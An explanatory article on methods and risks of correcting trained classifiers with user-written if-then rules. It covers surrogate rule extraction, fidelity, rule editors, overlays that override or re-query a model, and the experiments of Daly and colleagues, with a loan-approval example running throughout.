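# Correcting Trained Models with User-Written Rules: Methods and Risks

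## What it means to correct a trained model with a rule

A trained model is a program that makes predictions from patterns in past examples instead of following instructions written by a programmer. Lenders use such models to screen loan applications, insurers to handle claims, and email services to catch spam. People who work with a model sometimes find that it gets a whole class of cases wrong, and they can often state the correction in a sentence, such as "approve applicants over 26, not over 30." Research on incorporating such corrections into a model goes by several names, including model editing and interactive machine learning.

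### Classifiers and decision boundaries

Much of this research concerns classifiers, which are models that assign each case to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "approve" and "reject". A classifier receives each case as a list of features, which are recorded facts like age, income, education and years in the current job. Training starts from a table of past cases, each with a label giving its correct class. A learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that turn features into a prediction, until the predictions mostly match the labels. A small model may have a dozen parameters, but a large neural network has billions (engineers usually call them weights), and a loan officer could interpret hardly any of them.

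A model can do well on its training data by memorising it, so developers set some cases aside before training and measure accuracy on these held-out data.

We can plot each applicant as a point on a chart, with age on one axis and income on the other. The decision boundary is the line where the model's prediction changes from "reject" to "approve". Real models have more features, and so more dimensions, but the same idea applies. Correcting a model with a rule means moving this boundary in one region, ideally without changing it elsewhere.

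### The loan example

*User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations* (Daly, Mattetti and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a lender whose policy is to approve anyone over 30 with an income above 50,000 and a master's degree. A model trained on the lender's past decisions learns this pattern without being given the policy, and it also uses many features that the policy doesn't mention. If the lender then lowers the age threshold to 26, the model will probably keep rejecting people aged 27 to 30 who now qualify.

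Testing on held-out data will not expose the problem, because those data come from the same years as the training data and their labels reflect the old policy. A model that is wrong about every one of these applicants can still score well, and a correct edit would even lower its score.

A loan officer who wants to correct a model's predictions might write the rule "IF age > 26 AND income > 50,000 AND education = master's THEN approve." This is a feedback rule, an if-then statement in which a user specifies what the model should predict for the cases the rule describes. The "if" part, called the clause, is a set of conditions that must all hold. *FROTE* (Alkan, Wei and colleagues, 2022) builds each condition from a feature, an operator and a value. For a category such as education, the operator can only be "equals" or "does not equal", while for a number it can be "equals" or any of the four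 inequalities.

The coverage of a rule is the set of cases that satisfy its clause. In symbols, for a clause *s* and a data set *D* of cases with features *x* and labels *y*,

cov(*s*, *D*) = {(*x*, *y*) ∈ *D* : *x* satisfies *s*}.

The label does not affect whether a rule covers someone. The officer's rule covers both a 28-year-old and a 45-year-old who each have a master's degree and an income of 60,000, though the model probably approves the 45-year-old already. A rule therefore usually covers more people than the edit is for.

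Alkan and colleagues allow the "then" part of a rule to give either a single class or a probability for each class. A deterministic rule names one class, which is easiest for the person writing it. A probabilistic rule might give approval a 90 per cent chance, which is useful when the expert is unsure or to guard against overconfident experts.

Rules also differ in how strictly they bind the model. A hard rule always decides the cases it covers. A soft rule only influences the model, so the officer may write a flat "approve" and find that the edited model still rejects some of the applicants covered. Some corrections do not fit the if-then form because they specify neither a class nor a group of applicants. An example is "The chance of approval should never fall as income rises", which is a constraint, a condition that the model's outputs must satisfy or that training pushes them towards.

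Even a rule as plain as the officer's can be ambiguous. Suppose the model rejects a 28-year-old who meets all three conditions but has a string of missed payments. Read literally, the rule approves this applicant, but the officer may have meant only that age should stop counting against people between 26 and 30, with everything else weighing as before. Daly and colleagues raise this problem with the simplest remedy, a filter that overwrites the model's answers, because the filter cannot detect whether age was the reason for a rejection. They also explain why the lender should not just replace the model with rules. A user can rarely write down the entire basis for a decision, and rules that matched the model's accuracy might be too complicated to read.

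### When people reach for a rule

A change of policy is the cleanest case. The old labels were right when somebody recorded them, and they are wrong now.

People also write rules when the data lack or distort something they know. A lender that has only worked in cities has almost no farmers in its records, but an officer who knows that farm income arrives once a year can add that knowledge as a rule. Alkan and colleagues assume that future cases will differ from the training data, and that an expert understands the difference and can express it in rules. The difference could arise, for example, from unrepresentative data or a change of policy.

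A user may also want to correct a model that has learned a pattern they reject. The survey *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes image classifiers that rely on watermarks because a watermark happened to accompany the right answer in the training pictures. Such a model is accurate in training but performs poorly on real images without the watermark, and standard evaluation does not easily catch the fault. The survey reports the same kind of fault in models for diagnosing COVID-19. In these cases the user objects to the reason for a prediction, and "ignore the watermark" is closer to a constraint than to a feedback rule. A lender whose model relies on postcodes would be in the same position.

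### Why not fix the data or wait

The conventional remedy is to retrain the model on better data. Either somebody relabels the old applications to match the new policy, or the lender waits until it has made enough decisions under that policy. Daly and colleagues call relabelling labour-intensive, which seems overstated for a rule as precise as the officer's, since a short script could find every past applicant who satisfies the clause and switch the label. Relabelling does take a lot of work when the new label depends on judgement as well as on the clause. A script also cannot help if the lender's files contain few relevant applicants.

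While the lender waits for new cases, the model stays in service and stays wrong, as Alkan and colleagues point out. If the lender acts on the model's predictions without review, the new records will repeat the old mistakes. Waiting may not be an option for a spam filter, where a new policy has to take effect at once.

Active learning reduces the number of labels a person must supply, because the algorithm selects the cases whose labels would help most. Alkan and colleagues doubt that it reduces the number enough, and in a deployed system it may not be possible to choose which cases turn up. People also dislike the work. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes a study in which volunteers taught a robot by answering its stream of questions. They found the questions annoying, and some said they had stopped paying attention to what they were teaching.

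### How a rule differs from other corrections

A label corrects the model at one point, and the learning algorithm determines how far the decision boundary moves around that point. A rule lets the user choose the whole region to correct. This control is the main attraction of rules and also their main danger, because a badly chosen region can cause errors for everyone inside it.

Overriding a single decision is an even smaller step. If the officer approves the rejected 28-year-old by hand, the model will still reject another applicant just like her next week. *Editable Machine Learning Models*, which presents software for editing rule-based models, notes that European data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions, but intervening in one case need not change the model.

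An engineer can also change the weights directly, but a weight usually affects every case and has no clause limiting where the change applies. Amershi and colleagues describe an experiment in which ordinary users could adjust how strongly a text classifier associated a word with a topic, such as "job" with résumés. Most participants made their classifiers significantly more accurate, but they struggled to understand why changing one word's weight altered predictions for messages that seemed unrelated to that word.

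Rules are also used in machine learning to label raw data for training a first model. This looks similar to correcting a trained model, but there is no existing model whose accuracy must be preserved. Someone who edits a trained model already trusts most of it, and as Alkan and colleagues frame the task, the edit should not reduce accuracy on cases that no rule covers.

### From expert systems to interactive machine learning

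People were correcting software with rules long before most software learned from data. The expert systems of the 1980s consisted entirely of rules that specialists dictated and programmers encoded, and keeping the rules up to date was the hard part. XCON, which configured computer systems for the manufacturer DEC, grew to 6,200 rules in seven years. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) reports that about half of the rules changed every year and that the system, although it performed well, was becoming harder to change.

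Paul Compton and R. Jansen met the same problem in Sydney with GARVAN-ES1, a medical expert system that added clinical comments to laboratory reports. They responded by developing ripple-down rules. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) traces the method's history. It began with the observation that experts who are asked how they reach a conclusion justify it rather than describe the process, and that their justification depends on the case. So Compton and Jansen stopped trying to extract complete knowledge in advance and instead collected it each time the system made a mistake.

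Richards explains the procedure with animals. The system has a rule that anything that croaks is a frog, and it stores the frog that prompted the rule as the rule's cornerstone case. When the system is given a toad, which also croaks, it labels the toad a frog. The expert supplies the right label and picks a feature that distinguishes the toad from the stored frog, such as its short back legs. The software adds the new rule as an exception beneath the frog rule, which stays unchanged. It checks the exception only after the frog rule has fired, so animals that do not croak are unaffected, and it still classifies the stored frog as a frog. However, comparing the toad with a single stored frog cannot rule out mistakes about other frogs.

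The method worked with real experts outside the laboratory that invented it. PEIRS, a system for interpreting chemical pathology results, went into routine use at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney with about 200 rules. A pathology registrar brought the total to roughly 2,000, most of them added while the system was in use, according to *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*. PEIRS ran for about four years, until the hospital installed a new information system that could not send cases to it. The same survey reports that pathologists using a later commercial system took a median of a minute or two to add a rule, and that the largest rule base had about 16,000 rules. These figures come largely from the vendor, in which Compton has a small shareholding.

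Because experts' time is expensive, Kang, Preston and Compton replaced the expert with a program for the controlled tests in *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*. They ran a rule-learning algorithm on the whole of each data set, including the quarter reserved for testing, and used the resulting rules to choose the conditions an expert would have chosen. On three data sets, the systems built this way made about as many errors as rules learned directly from the training cases, except when the program picked its conditions at random. Most later evaluations of rule-based correction also simulate the user. Simulated experts of this sort don't reproduce the effects of boredom or misread features, and the one used by Kang and colleagues also had indirect access to the test answers.

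In these early systems, the rules were the whole program, with no trained model underneath. *Paul Compton's home page* describes later work that uses ripple-down rules as a wrapper around another system, possibly a machine-learned one. That system supplies the default answer, and a rule overrides it where an expert has found an error.

Researchers in human-computer interaction started instead with learned models and looked for ways to let people steer them. The phrase "interactive machine learning" was the title of a 2001 article about users who build classifiers themselves, but it is usually credited to Fails and Olsen's *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003). Their tool, Crayons, let people with no training in the field teach a classifier to separate an object from its background. The user painted a few strokes on an image, looked at the result, and painted again where it was wrong. Amershi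 and colleagues later described the updates in such systems as rapid, focused on one aspect of the model, and small enough that no single correction changes the model drastically.

The strokes in Crayons are still labels. Amershi and colleagues use a study of email classification to show that people want to give more than labels. The experimenters put explanations of the classifier's predictions on paper and invited participants to correct its mistakes in any way they liked. They collected about 500 pieces of feedback, including suggestions for new features and different weights on existing ones. The study is good evidence of what feedback people want to give, but because the prototypes were on paper, it doesn't show whether that feedback improves a model.

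### Where a rule can enter

Teso and colleagues sort the methods in their survey partly by how each incorporates user feedback. Their scheme, with one addition, gives five places where the officer's rule could go.

- At prediction time, software compares each application with the rule and adjusts the answer, while the trained model stays as it was. The overlay of Daly and colleagues works here.
- In the data, the developers relabel old applications or add synthetic ones that follow the rule, and then retrain. This is the approach of Alkan and colleagues.
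- In the parameters, somebody changes the model's numbers by hand, which is practical when the model is simple enough to show what each number does.
- In the training objective, the quantity that the learning algorithm tries to minimise, the developers add a penalty for predictions that break the rule.
- In an instruction, the officer writes the rule in ordinary language and a language model reads it along with the application. The 2022 survey has no entry for this route.

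How strictly a rule is enforced depends largely on where it is applied. Software that acts at prediction time can enforce a hard rule because it determines every final answer. A rule added through the data or a penalty is normally soft because training balances it against all the other examples. A language model may also not follow a rule given as an instruction.

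## How users read a model as rules and write a correction

A loan officer with a new lending policy can copy a rule from it, but an officer who only suspects that the model treats young applicants badly first needs to see how it treats them. The officer can't see this from the weights of a neural network. The usual solution is to fit surrogate rules, which are readable rules that imitate the predictions of a model too complicated to read. The officer then edits the rules that look wrong.

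### From predictions to rules

To fit surrogate rules, a developer runs the trained model *M* on a table of applicants and records each prediction, ŷ = *M*(*x*). The developer then trains a second, readable model *T* on the same applicants in the usual way, except that the labels are the recorded predictions instead of the true outcomes. If *M* wrongly rejects 28-year-olds, *T* should reject them too, because the officer can't correct a mistake that the rules leave out. Since this training doesn't need true outcomes, the developer can also invent applicants and run *M* on them where the table has few records.

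The readable model may be a decision tree, a flowchart of yes/no questions that ends in a prediction. *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses one in its rule editor. Each path through the tree is a rule, and every applicant follows exactly one path.

Another option is a Boolean rule set, which is a list of clauses joined by "or". It approves any applicant who satisfies one or more clauses. Daly and colleagues fit two such sets to their model, one for each class, using a method that Dash, Günlük and Wei introduced in *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation* (2018).

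The method needs yes/no conditions, so the developer first converts each feature into a list of them, such as "education = master's", "age > 30" and "age > 40". The choice of cut-points affects the rules the officer sees. If the only age cut-points are 30 and 40, the rules may show 30 even though the model's boundary is 33.

With *d* conditions there are 2<sup>*d*</sup> − 1 possible clauses, because each condition is either in a clause or out of it, and the empty clause doesn't count. Thirty conditions already give more than a billion. A program could in theory list every clause and pick the best small subset, but *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation* (2021) warns that this may take too much computation in practice. Column generation gets round the problem by creating clauses only when they might help:

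1. The program starts with a small pool of candidate clauses.
2. It finds the combination from the pool that makes the fewest errors within a limit on complexity. At this stage it may select a fraction of a clause, which makes the problem much easier to solve.
3. It uses that solution to search for a clause outside the pool that could reduce the error, and adds it.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until it finds no such clause or runs out of time, and then chooses whole clauses from the pool.

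*Fair Decision Rules for Binary Classification* (2021) uses the same approach for rule sets that must also meet fairness constraints. When Dash and colleagues compared their method with three recent alternatives on 15 data sets, it gave the best trade-off between accuracy and simplicity on seven. Their method also gives an upper bound on how far the chosen rules are from the best possible set on the training data. When a surrogate imitates its model badly, this bound helps the developer judge whether a longer search could improve the rules or whether the model is too complicated for a rule set that short.

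### Fidelity

Fidelity is the share of cases on which the surrogate rules give the same prediction as the model:

fidelity = (number of cases where *T*(*x*) = *M*(*x*)) / (number of cases).

It is separate from accuracy. Rules can describe a bad model perfectly, and for someone who wants to correct the model, they should.

Chen and colleagues measured fidelity in a later experiment with 43 people. Their trees' predictions matched a neural network's in 97.5 per cent of cases for income, 96.8 per cent for house prices and 96.5 per cent for heart disease. These were easy conditions, with four or five features per task and a network of about 150 neurons. They capped the trees at four levels and 16 end points so that participants could read them. They found no clear sign that lower fidelity led to worse edits, but fidelity varied so little that they could easily have missed a real effect.

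A surrogate can also match the model well on average but fail in the one region that matters to the user. Suppose a lender has 1,000 past applicants and a surrogate that applies a single rule, "IF age > 30 AND income > 50,000 AND education = master's THEN approve", and rejects everyone else. Sixty of the applicants are aged 27 to 30 and meet the other two conditions. The surrogate rejects all 60, but the model approves the 40 who have held their current job for at least three years and rejects the other 20.

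| Applicants | Number | Rule and model agree | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 27 to 30, other conditions met | 60 | 20 | 33% |
| Everyone else | 940 | 930 | 99% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The officer sees a fidelity of 95 per cent and changes the age threshold from 30 to 26, expecting 60 more approvals. If the lender enforces the new rule strictly, only 20 decisions change. The bigger problem is that the model rejected those 20 people for their short job histories, not their age, so the officer has waived a check on job history that the displayed rule did not include.

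A developer could catch this by calculating fidelity separately for applicants who satisfy the old clause or the new one but not both. Adding a clause about job history to the surrogate would fix the description but make the rule set longer. For complicated models, the rule set can become too long for anyone to read in full. A tree with ten levels, for example, can have 1,024 end points.

### Editing a displayed rule

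Daly and colleagues let the user change any part of a displayed rule. Starting from "IF age > 30 AND income > 50,000 AND education = master's THEN approve", the officer could make these edits:

| Edit | Change to the loan rule | Effect on coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Add a condition | AND occupation = sales | Narrower |
| Delete a condition | Remove age > 30 | Wider |
| Change a threshold | age > 26 | Wider |
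| Change a category | education = doctorate | A different group |
| Change an operator | age < 30 | A different group |
| Change the label | THEN reject | The same group, with the opposite prediction |

Narrowing a rule, unlike widening it, leaves open how to treat the people it no longer covers, such as those aged 31 to 35 when the officer raises the age threshold from 30 to 35. A feedback rule written from scratch specifies nothing about people outside its coverage. But Daly and colleagues' system stores the original rule beside the edited one and treats the narrowing as an instruction to reject the people who no longer qualify. An officer who meant to let the model decide would get the wrong result.

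Storing both versions also lets the software work out that the officer changed only the age condition, which it could not do from the new rule alone.

An edit to a tree can affect more rules than it appears to. The threshold in the first question is part of every path below it, so changing that threshold can alter the coverage of every rule in the tree.

### What people do with rule editors

*AIMEE* (2022) presents the AI Model Explorer and Editor, a tool in which users edit surrogate rules, see how the decision boundary moves and compare the model before and after. Its developers wanted to spare people from changing individual rows of data. *AIMEE* (2023) reports an exploratory study of how rules support AI developers, made up of two user studies with 23 participants in total. Participants interpreted the rules correctly, described benefits and drawbacks of working with them, and identified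 ways that rules could help people collaborate. These results suggest that people can read rules, at least those who build models, but writing a good rule is harder.

Before building their full system, Chen and colleagues gave a basic rule editor to 14 university students, most of them from outside computer science, and asked them to think aloud as they used it. Each student built rules for predicting incomes, house prices and heart disease, starting from a guideline rule that the researchers supplied. The editor displayed the accuracy of the student's rule throughout.

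All 14 participants finished all three tasks. Most preferred rules that matched their own reasoning, although the guideline rules were more accurate. One complained that "the more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic." The instructions probably encouraged this preference, since participants were asked for a rule they could understand and agree with, as well as for higher accuracy. Still, the preference suggests that a user may knowingly lower a model's accuracy, even when accuracy is the only measure on the screen.

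The students had the most trouble with thresholds. They often knew which feature mattered and in which direction, but not where to put the cut-off, and help with this was among their most frequent requests. One student asked for the normal range for resting blood pressure. Students wanted suggestions that were close to their first guess and didn't change the structure of their rule. A cardiologist would need less help, and an officer applying a written policy already has the number. But an officer working from experience may be sure that the age limit is too high without knowing whether it should be 26 or 28.

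Many students also made repeated rounds of small edits without reaching an accuracy they were happy with. One scrapped her rules after four rounds and started again.

In *A Study on Interaction in Human-In-The-Loop Machine Learning for Text Analytics*, Yang, Kandogan and colleagues (2019) compared writing rules from scratch with editing rules that a program had learned. They asked six engineers who specialise in rules for extracting text to pick out sentences about communication between the parties to a contract. Four used RulesLearner, a tool that displays rules learned from 28,174 labelled sentences and lets the user accept, reject or modify them. The other two used essentially the same interface without the learned rules. The rules in this study were the whole model, so they could not misrepresent it.

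The researchers tested the resulting rules on contracts from other companies and scored them by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of selected sentences that belong in the category) with recall (the share of sentences in the category that the rules select). Two engineers wrote rules from scratch. The one with experience similar to the editors' scored 0.22, and the other, who had over ten years in the field, scored 0.56. Three of the four editors scored above 0.22, and the best reached 0.55. This is promising, but the comparison includes only one engineer with similar experience.

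The fourth editor's rules scored 0.78 on the training contracts and 0.11 on the new ones. The tool always displayed the training score, and Yang and colleagues suspect that she built her rules around it. She said afterwards that she had not worked on this category before. Her result makes the students' stubbornness seem more reasonable, because a rule that makes sense to someone who knows the subject may work on new cases where a rule tuned to the displayed score fails.

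Yang and colleagues also report that the engineers beat a neural network by 35.58 to 43.72 per cent. This looks like a mistake, because those figures match the network's own F1 scores, which ranged from 0.3558 to 0.4372, and the four editors averaged about 0.35. However, pooling the rules of three editors did beat the network in three of the four possible combinations, with a score of 0.55.

### Contradictory and implausible rules

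For some models, a developer can skip the surrogate and extract the rules directly. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data, that usually classifies a case by majority vote. Each path from a tree's root to a leaf is a rule. These rules are difficult to work with because there are so many of them and they don't agree.

Andrienko, Andrienko and Kathirgamanathan (2026), in *Interactive Visual Exploration of Rule-Based Model Logic*, extracted 9,939 rules from a 100-tree forest that classifies fishing vessel movements. Their framework, RuleSense, found 113 contradictory rules. It counts two rules as contradictory when they predict different classes and one rule's clause is strictly more general than the other's. Another 311 rules were redundant because a more general rule already gave the same prediction.

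Other rules didn't contradict any in the set but made little sense to anyone who knows ships. For example, 144 rules identified a vessel as entering or leaving port without using its distance from a port, and 53 identified a vessel as anchored without setting an upper limit on its speed. After removing the contradictory and redundant rules, the researchers deleted 612 implausible ones. Final accuracy on 4,798 labelled cases was 99.33 per cent, the same as at the start.

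Each rule contributes only one tree's vote out of 100, so deleting a few hundred of them may change very few outcomes even if some were sensible. A small effect therefore doesn't show that the deleted rules were useless. For the same reason, a user who corrects a single rule in a forest may not change the prediction.

Four machine learning experts reviewed the tool. Two of them regarded contradictions as a normal result of how a forest learns, and as signs of unstable reasoning or uncertainty in the regions where they occur. Those regions may be good places to ask the user for a rule. One expert warned that deleting even redundant rules could shift the balance of the forest's votes. Andrienko and colleagues advise against removing any rules without representative test data.

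### Retraining and unreadable features

Surrogate rules describe one version of a model. After retraining, the same procedure may produce different clauses, and Daly and colleagues point out that a user's stored edit may then refer to a rule that no longer appears. Suppose the officer changed "age > 30" to "age > 26", and next month's display has a clause about job history in place of the age rule. The system still has to apply the officer's edit, so Daly and colleagues' software also checks stored edits whose original rule has disappeared. The officer can't conclude from the new display alone that the model treats young applicants differently, because two quite different rule sets can describe nearly the same predictions.

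Users also need to understand a rule's features to understand the rule. Daly and colleagues fitted rules to a bank's marketing records to predict which customers would open a term deposit. One rule predicts "no" whenever "nr.employed", the number of employees, exceeds 5,076.20. Another predicts "no" if the previous campaign did not succeed with the customer and the last call lasted 368 seconds or less. A marketing manager could question the 368-second cutoff, but would have little basis for changing 5,076.20. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that their approach works best with features people can interpret.

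Images and sound are harder still, because a condition on a single pixel is meaningless to users. Chen and colleagues suggest extracting measurements that specialists already use and writing rules about those. They demonstrate this on heart recordings, with features such as the duration of one part of the heartbeat.

Sometimes the data lacks the feature the user needs. Andrienko and colleagues showed an epidemiologist the rules of a forest that predicted COVID-19 levels in Spanish provinces. With the researchers' help, the epidemiologist noticed that the model used the level in each past week but had no measure of whether cases were rising or falling. A condition that compares one feature with one fixed value can't express a trend, so the epidemiologist recommended adding a feature to the data.

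## Applying user rules on top of an unchanged model

A lender can enforce a new rule without changing its model by passing every prediction through an extra layer of software, called an overlay. The overlay applies the user's rules at the moment of prediction, so a policy change can take effect the same day, and switching a rule off restores the model's original answer.

### Plain overrides

The simplest overlay replaces the model's answer whenever a rule matches. Katz (2020), in *Guarded Deep Learning using Scenario-Based Modeling*, writes such an override as three parts, ⟨*P*, *Q*, *α*⟩. *P* is a condition on the model's inputs, *Q* is a condition on its outputs, and *α* is the answer to give when both hold. The loan officer's rule becomes

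⟨age > 26 ∧ income > 50,000 ∧ education = master's, true, approve⟩

where "true" means that the rule applies whatever the model predicted. The officer could instead set *Q* to "probability of approval at least 0.3". The override would then rescue borderline applicants and leave someone with a string of missed payments, whom the model gives a probability of 0.05, rejected. But the officer would have to choose the 0.3, and cut-offs were what the students in Chen and colleagues' study found hardest.

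Katz takes an example from DeepRM, a neural network that assigns computing resources to a queue of jobs. It sometimes chose to schedule a job that did not exist, so its developers added code that changes the choice to "pass" in those cases. An override suits this fault well because the choice was wrong however the network reached it, but loan decisions are rarely so clear-cut.

Plain overrides are common in commercial fraud detection. The payment company Stripe runs a fraud model for merchants and lets them add rules such as "block if the amount is over 1,000 dollars". According to Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls*, its AI controls do not override a merchant's custom rules. Compton also points to a 2023 credit-risk study that put expert rules around a learned model to correct its errors on cases that were too rare in its training data.

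Missing data can make a rule cover fewer cases than its author expects. Stripe's *Rules reference* says that any comparison with a missing value counts as false, even when the comparison is negated with "not". If a lender's software followed this convention, the rule "IF education ≠ master's THEN review" would not send applicants with no education on file to a reviewer.

### When several rules match

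Suppose the lender also rejects anyone who went bankrupt in the past year. A 28-year-old with a master's degree, an income of 60,000 and a bankruptcy in that period now matches two rules with opposite answers, so the software needs a way to choose between them. Oracle's *Configure a Hit Policy* lists the choices in Decision Model and Notation, a standard for decision tables. A table can allow only one rule to match, allow several if their outputs agree, take the first match, or take the output with the highest priority.

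Stripe applies "allow" rules first, then "block" rules, then "review" rules, and stops if an allow rule matches. In one of Stripe's examples, a merchant allows US payments with a normal risk level and blocks payments over 1,000 dollars, so a US payment of 1,500 dollars at normal risk goes through. *AI Assisted Workflow Optimization and Automation* (2026) describes a design that puts rejections first. A regulatory rejection outranks a block for risk, and both outrank a business approval. The bankrupt applicant would get a loan under Stripe's order but be refused under this one. Stripe's order helps a merchant protect good customers from false alarms, but a lender has to put legal requirements above an officer's rules.

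Ordering makes individual rules harder to understand. Aparício, Barata and colleagues (2020), in *ARMS*, study fraud systems that apply experts' rules after a model and let the highest-priority matching rule decide. They point out that a low-priority rule may perform very well only because higher-priority rules handle the awkward cases first. *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* (2024) makes the general point that a rule's role in an ordered list depends on its rank as well as its condition. To know which cases a rule decides, a reader has to exclude every case that higher-priority rules cover. *Truly Unordered Probabilistic Rule Sets for Multi-class Classification* (2022) warns that this becomes impractical with many rules.

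Katz proposes letting rules block answers instead of choosing them. The software then takes the network's highest-scoring answer that no rule has blocked. Two rules that block different answers can both take effect without being ranked. This works best when there are many possible answers. If the only answers are "approve" and "reject", blocking one forces the other, and if one rule blocks "approve" while another blocks "reject", the system has nothing to output.

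### Changing the input and querying the model again

The overlay of Daly and colleagues tests whether age was the reason for a rejection by changing the applicant's age and running the model a second time. Along with the old and new versions of each edited rule, it stores a transformation *t*, which is a small program that changes the input. Write *e* for the old clause, *e*′ for the new one and *M* for the model. When an application *x* arrives, the software takes these steps:

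1. It runs the model to get a prediction *p* = *M*(*x*), and finds the surrogate rules that explain this prediction.
2. It looks up stored edits of those surrogate rules. If this produces no answer, it goes through the remaining edits in the table.
3. It tests *x* against *e* and *e*′. If *x* satisfies neither clause, the edit does not apply.
4. It sets a target answer *p*′. If *x* satisfies *e*′, the target is the label in the user's rule. If *x* satisfies only *e*, the target is the opposite label.
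5. If *p* already equals *p*′, the prediction stands. Otherwise the software runs the model on the changed input *t*(*x*).
6. It returns both *M*(*t*(*x*)), the soft answer, and *p*′, the hard answer. The lender's application decides which one to use.

When an edit keeps the rule's label, the transformation has to satisfy

*e*′(*x*) = 1 ⇔ *e*(*t*(*x*)) = 1,

which means that the changed applicant meets the old clause exactly when the real applicant meets the new one.

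For example, the officer's edit from "age > 30" to "age > 26" could change the outcome for a 28-year-old with a master's degree and an income of 60,000 whom the model rejects. The old approval clause doesn't cover her, so a different rule explains her rejection and the direct lookup finds nothing. The software then searches the rest of the table and finds the officer's edit, because she satisfies the new clause but not the old one, and the target is "approve". It sets her age to 31, one year above the old threshold, and runs the model again with everything else unchanged. If the model approves this version, the software approves the real applicant and reports the rule it used and the change it made.

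An applicant with many missed payments would probably stay rejected at 31.

### Why a soft answer can still be a rejection

The transformation changes only the features in the edited conditions. Other features that usually rise with age, such as years in the current job, keep the values of a 28-year-old.

Suppose that, for applicants who meet the income and education conditions, the model computes

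score = 0.1 × age + 0.3 × years in current job

and approves scores of 5 or more. Suppose also that most applicants started their current job at 24. A typical 30-year-old then scores 3.0 + 1.8 = 4.8 and a typical 31-year-old scores 3.1 + 2.1 = 5.2, so a surrogate rule could reasonably display the boundary as "age > 30". The overlay treats two 28-year-olds as follows:

| Years in current job | Score at 28 | Score with age set to 31 | Soft answer | Hard answer |
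|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4.9 | 5.2 | Approve | Approve |
| 4 | 4.0 | 4.3 | Reject | Approve |

The applicant with four years in the job is typical. Her soft answer is a rejection because the surrogate rule attributed an effect to age that came mostly from job history. An officer who expected the new policy to help applicants like her would see almost no change.

Soft answers also depend on the displayed threshold being close to the model's real boundary. If the surrogate shows a threshold of 30 but the model starts approving people at 33, setting the age to 31 will still result in a rejection. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that the clauses only approximate the boundary. They suggest that the fixed margin of one could be replaced by a search for "flip points", the smallest changes in a single numerical feature that alter the prediction.

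Hard answers avoid both problems but can affect people the edit was not about. For example, a 45-year-old whom the model rejects for missed payments satisfies both the old clause and the new one. The transformation doesn't change her age, so her soft answer is still a rejection, but her hard answer is "approve". Daly and colleagues offer hard answers for cases like regulatory compliance, where the rule must hold regardless of what the model would predict.

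### Cases between the old and new clauses

Step 4 turns a narrowed clause into an instruction to reject the people it no longer covers. In an example from Daly and colleagues, a user changes "age > 26" to "age > 30" in a rule with the label "approve". Someone aged 28 satisfies only the old clause, so the software flips the target to "reject", sets the age to 25 and runs the model again.

Suppose the lender has 50 applicants aged 31 to 35 who meet the income and education conditions, and the model approves 40 of them. The officer raises the age threshold from 30 to 35, intending to guarantee approval only above 35 and leave younger applicants to the model. If the overlay worked as the officer intended, all 40 would keep their approvals, but with hard answers it rejects them all.

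With soft answers, the result depends on each person's other features. Under the scoring formula above, a 33-year-old with nine years in the job scores 6.0. When the software sets the age to 29, the score falls to 5.6 and the person is still approved. For a 33-year-old with six years in the job, the same change lowers the score from 5.1 to 4.7, and the person is no longer approved.

Adding a condition to a clause can affect far more people. If 200 applicants satisfy the original clause and 30 of them work in sales, adding "AND occupation = sales" gives the other 170 a target of "reject".

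Flipping the label would be correct if the surrogate's approval rules listed every way to get a loan and the applicant no longer satisfied any of them. But the flipping step compares only the old and new versions of the edited rule, so it can reject someone whom a different approval rule still covers. It also works only with two classes, because if the classes were "approve", "reject" and "refer to a manager", "approve" would have no single opposite. A safer design would ask the user, whenever an edit narrows a clause, whether the people left out should get the opposite answer or the model's own.

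### What the experiments found

Daly and colleagues tested the overlay on four public data sets from the UCI repository, a standard collection for machine learning research. The model was always a logistic regression, which calculates a weighted score much like the one above and converts it into a probability. They repeated each experiment with 50 random shuffles of the data.

Daly and colleagues simulated the user rather than recruiting people. They did this with the same rule-learning method that produces the surrogate rules, but trained this copy on the true labels of the entire data set.

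| Data set | Cases | Features | Accuracy of the simulated user's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 958 | 9 | 99.2% |
| Bank marketing | 45,211 | 17 | 90.3% |
| Breast cancer | 569 | 32 | 97.6% |
| Banknotes | 1,372 | 5 | 97.6% |

The main experiment used a fifth of the data for testing and another fifth to train the initial model. The remaining cases were then fed in, and the model was retrained after each further fifth. Between retrainings, whenever no stored edit applied to a new case, the software compared the surrogate's rule and label with the simulated user's. If they differed, it stored the simulated user's version as an edit. Between retrainings, soft answers were more accurate than the model alone and, in most cases, more accurate than hard answers. This fits the idea behind the overlay, since a short rule leaves out information that the model still uses.

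Tic-tac-toe was the exception, with hard answers beating both the soft answers and the model. Three in a row wins the game whatever else is on the board, so consulting the model can't improve on a correct rule. A lending policy that the officer must apply exactly is closer to tic-tac-toe than to the medical data.

Another experiment tested whether rules could replace retraining. The overlay's model was trained only on the first fifth of the data, while a competing model was repeatedly retrained. On the banknote data, soft answers lost relatively little from the lack of retraining. On tic-tac-toe, the competing model moved ahead after its first retraining.

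The last experiment started from a much weaker model, trained on 2 per cent of the data (about 11 patients for breast cancer). An active learning system then chose 200 cases in batches of ten, received their true labels and retrained after every batch. The overlay received labels and rules for the same cases but never retrained. Hard answers quickly overtook active learning. Active learning quickly overtook soft answers, because they change the input and run the model again, and a model that has learned almost nothing gives another poor prediction.

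The result for hard answers is weaker evidence about users than it seems. Each label told the active learner about one case, while each rule summarised a pattern that the simulated user had found in the full data set. The simulated user was trained on that full set, so it apparently had access to the test cases, an advantage that Kang and colleagues' simulated expert also had. Daly and colleagues also kept the stored edits free of conflict, whereas real users would sometimes contradict one another.

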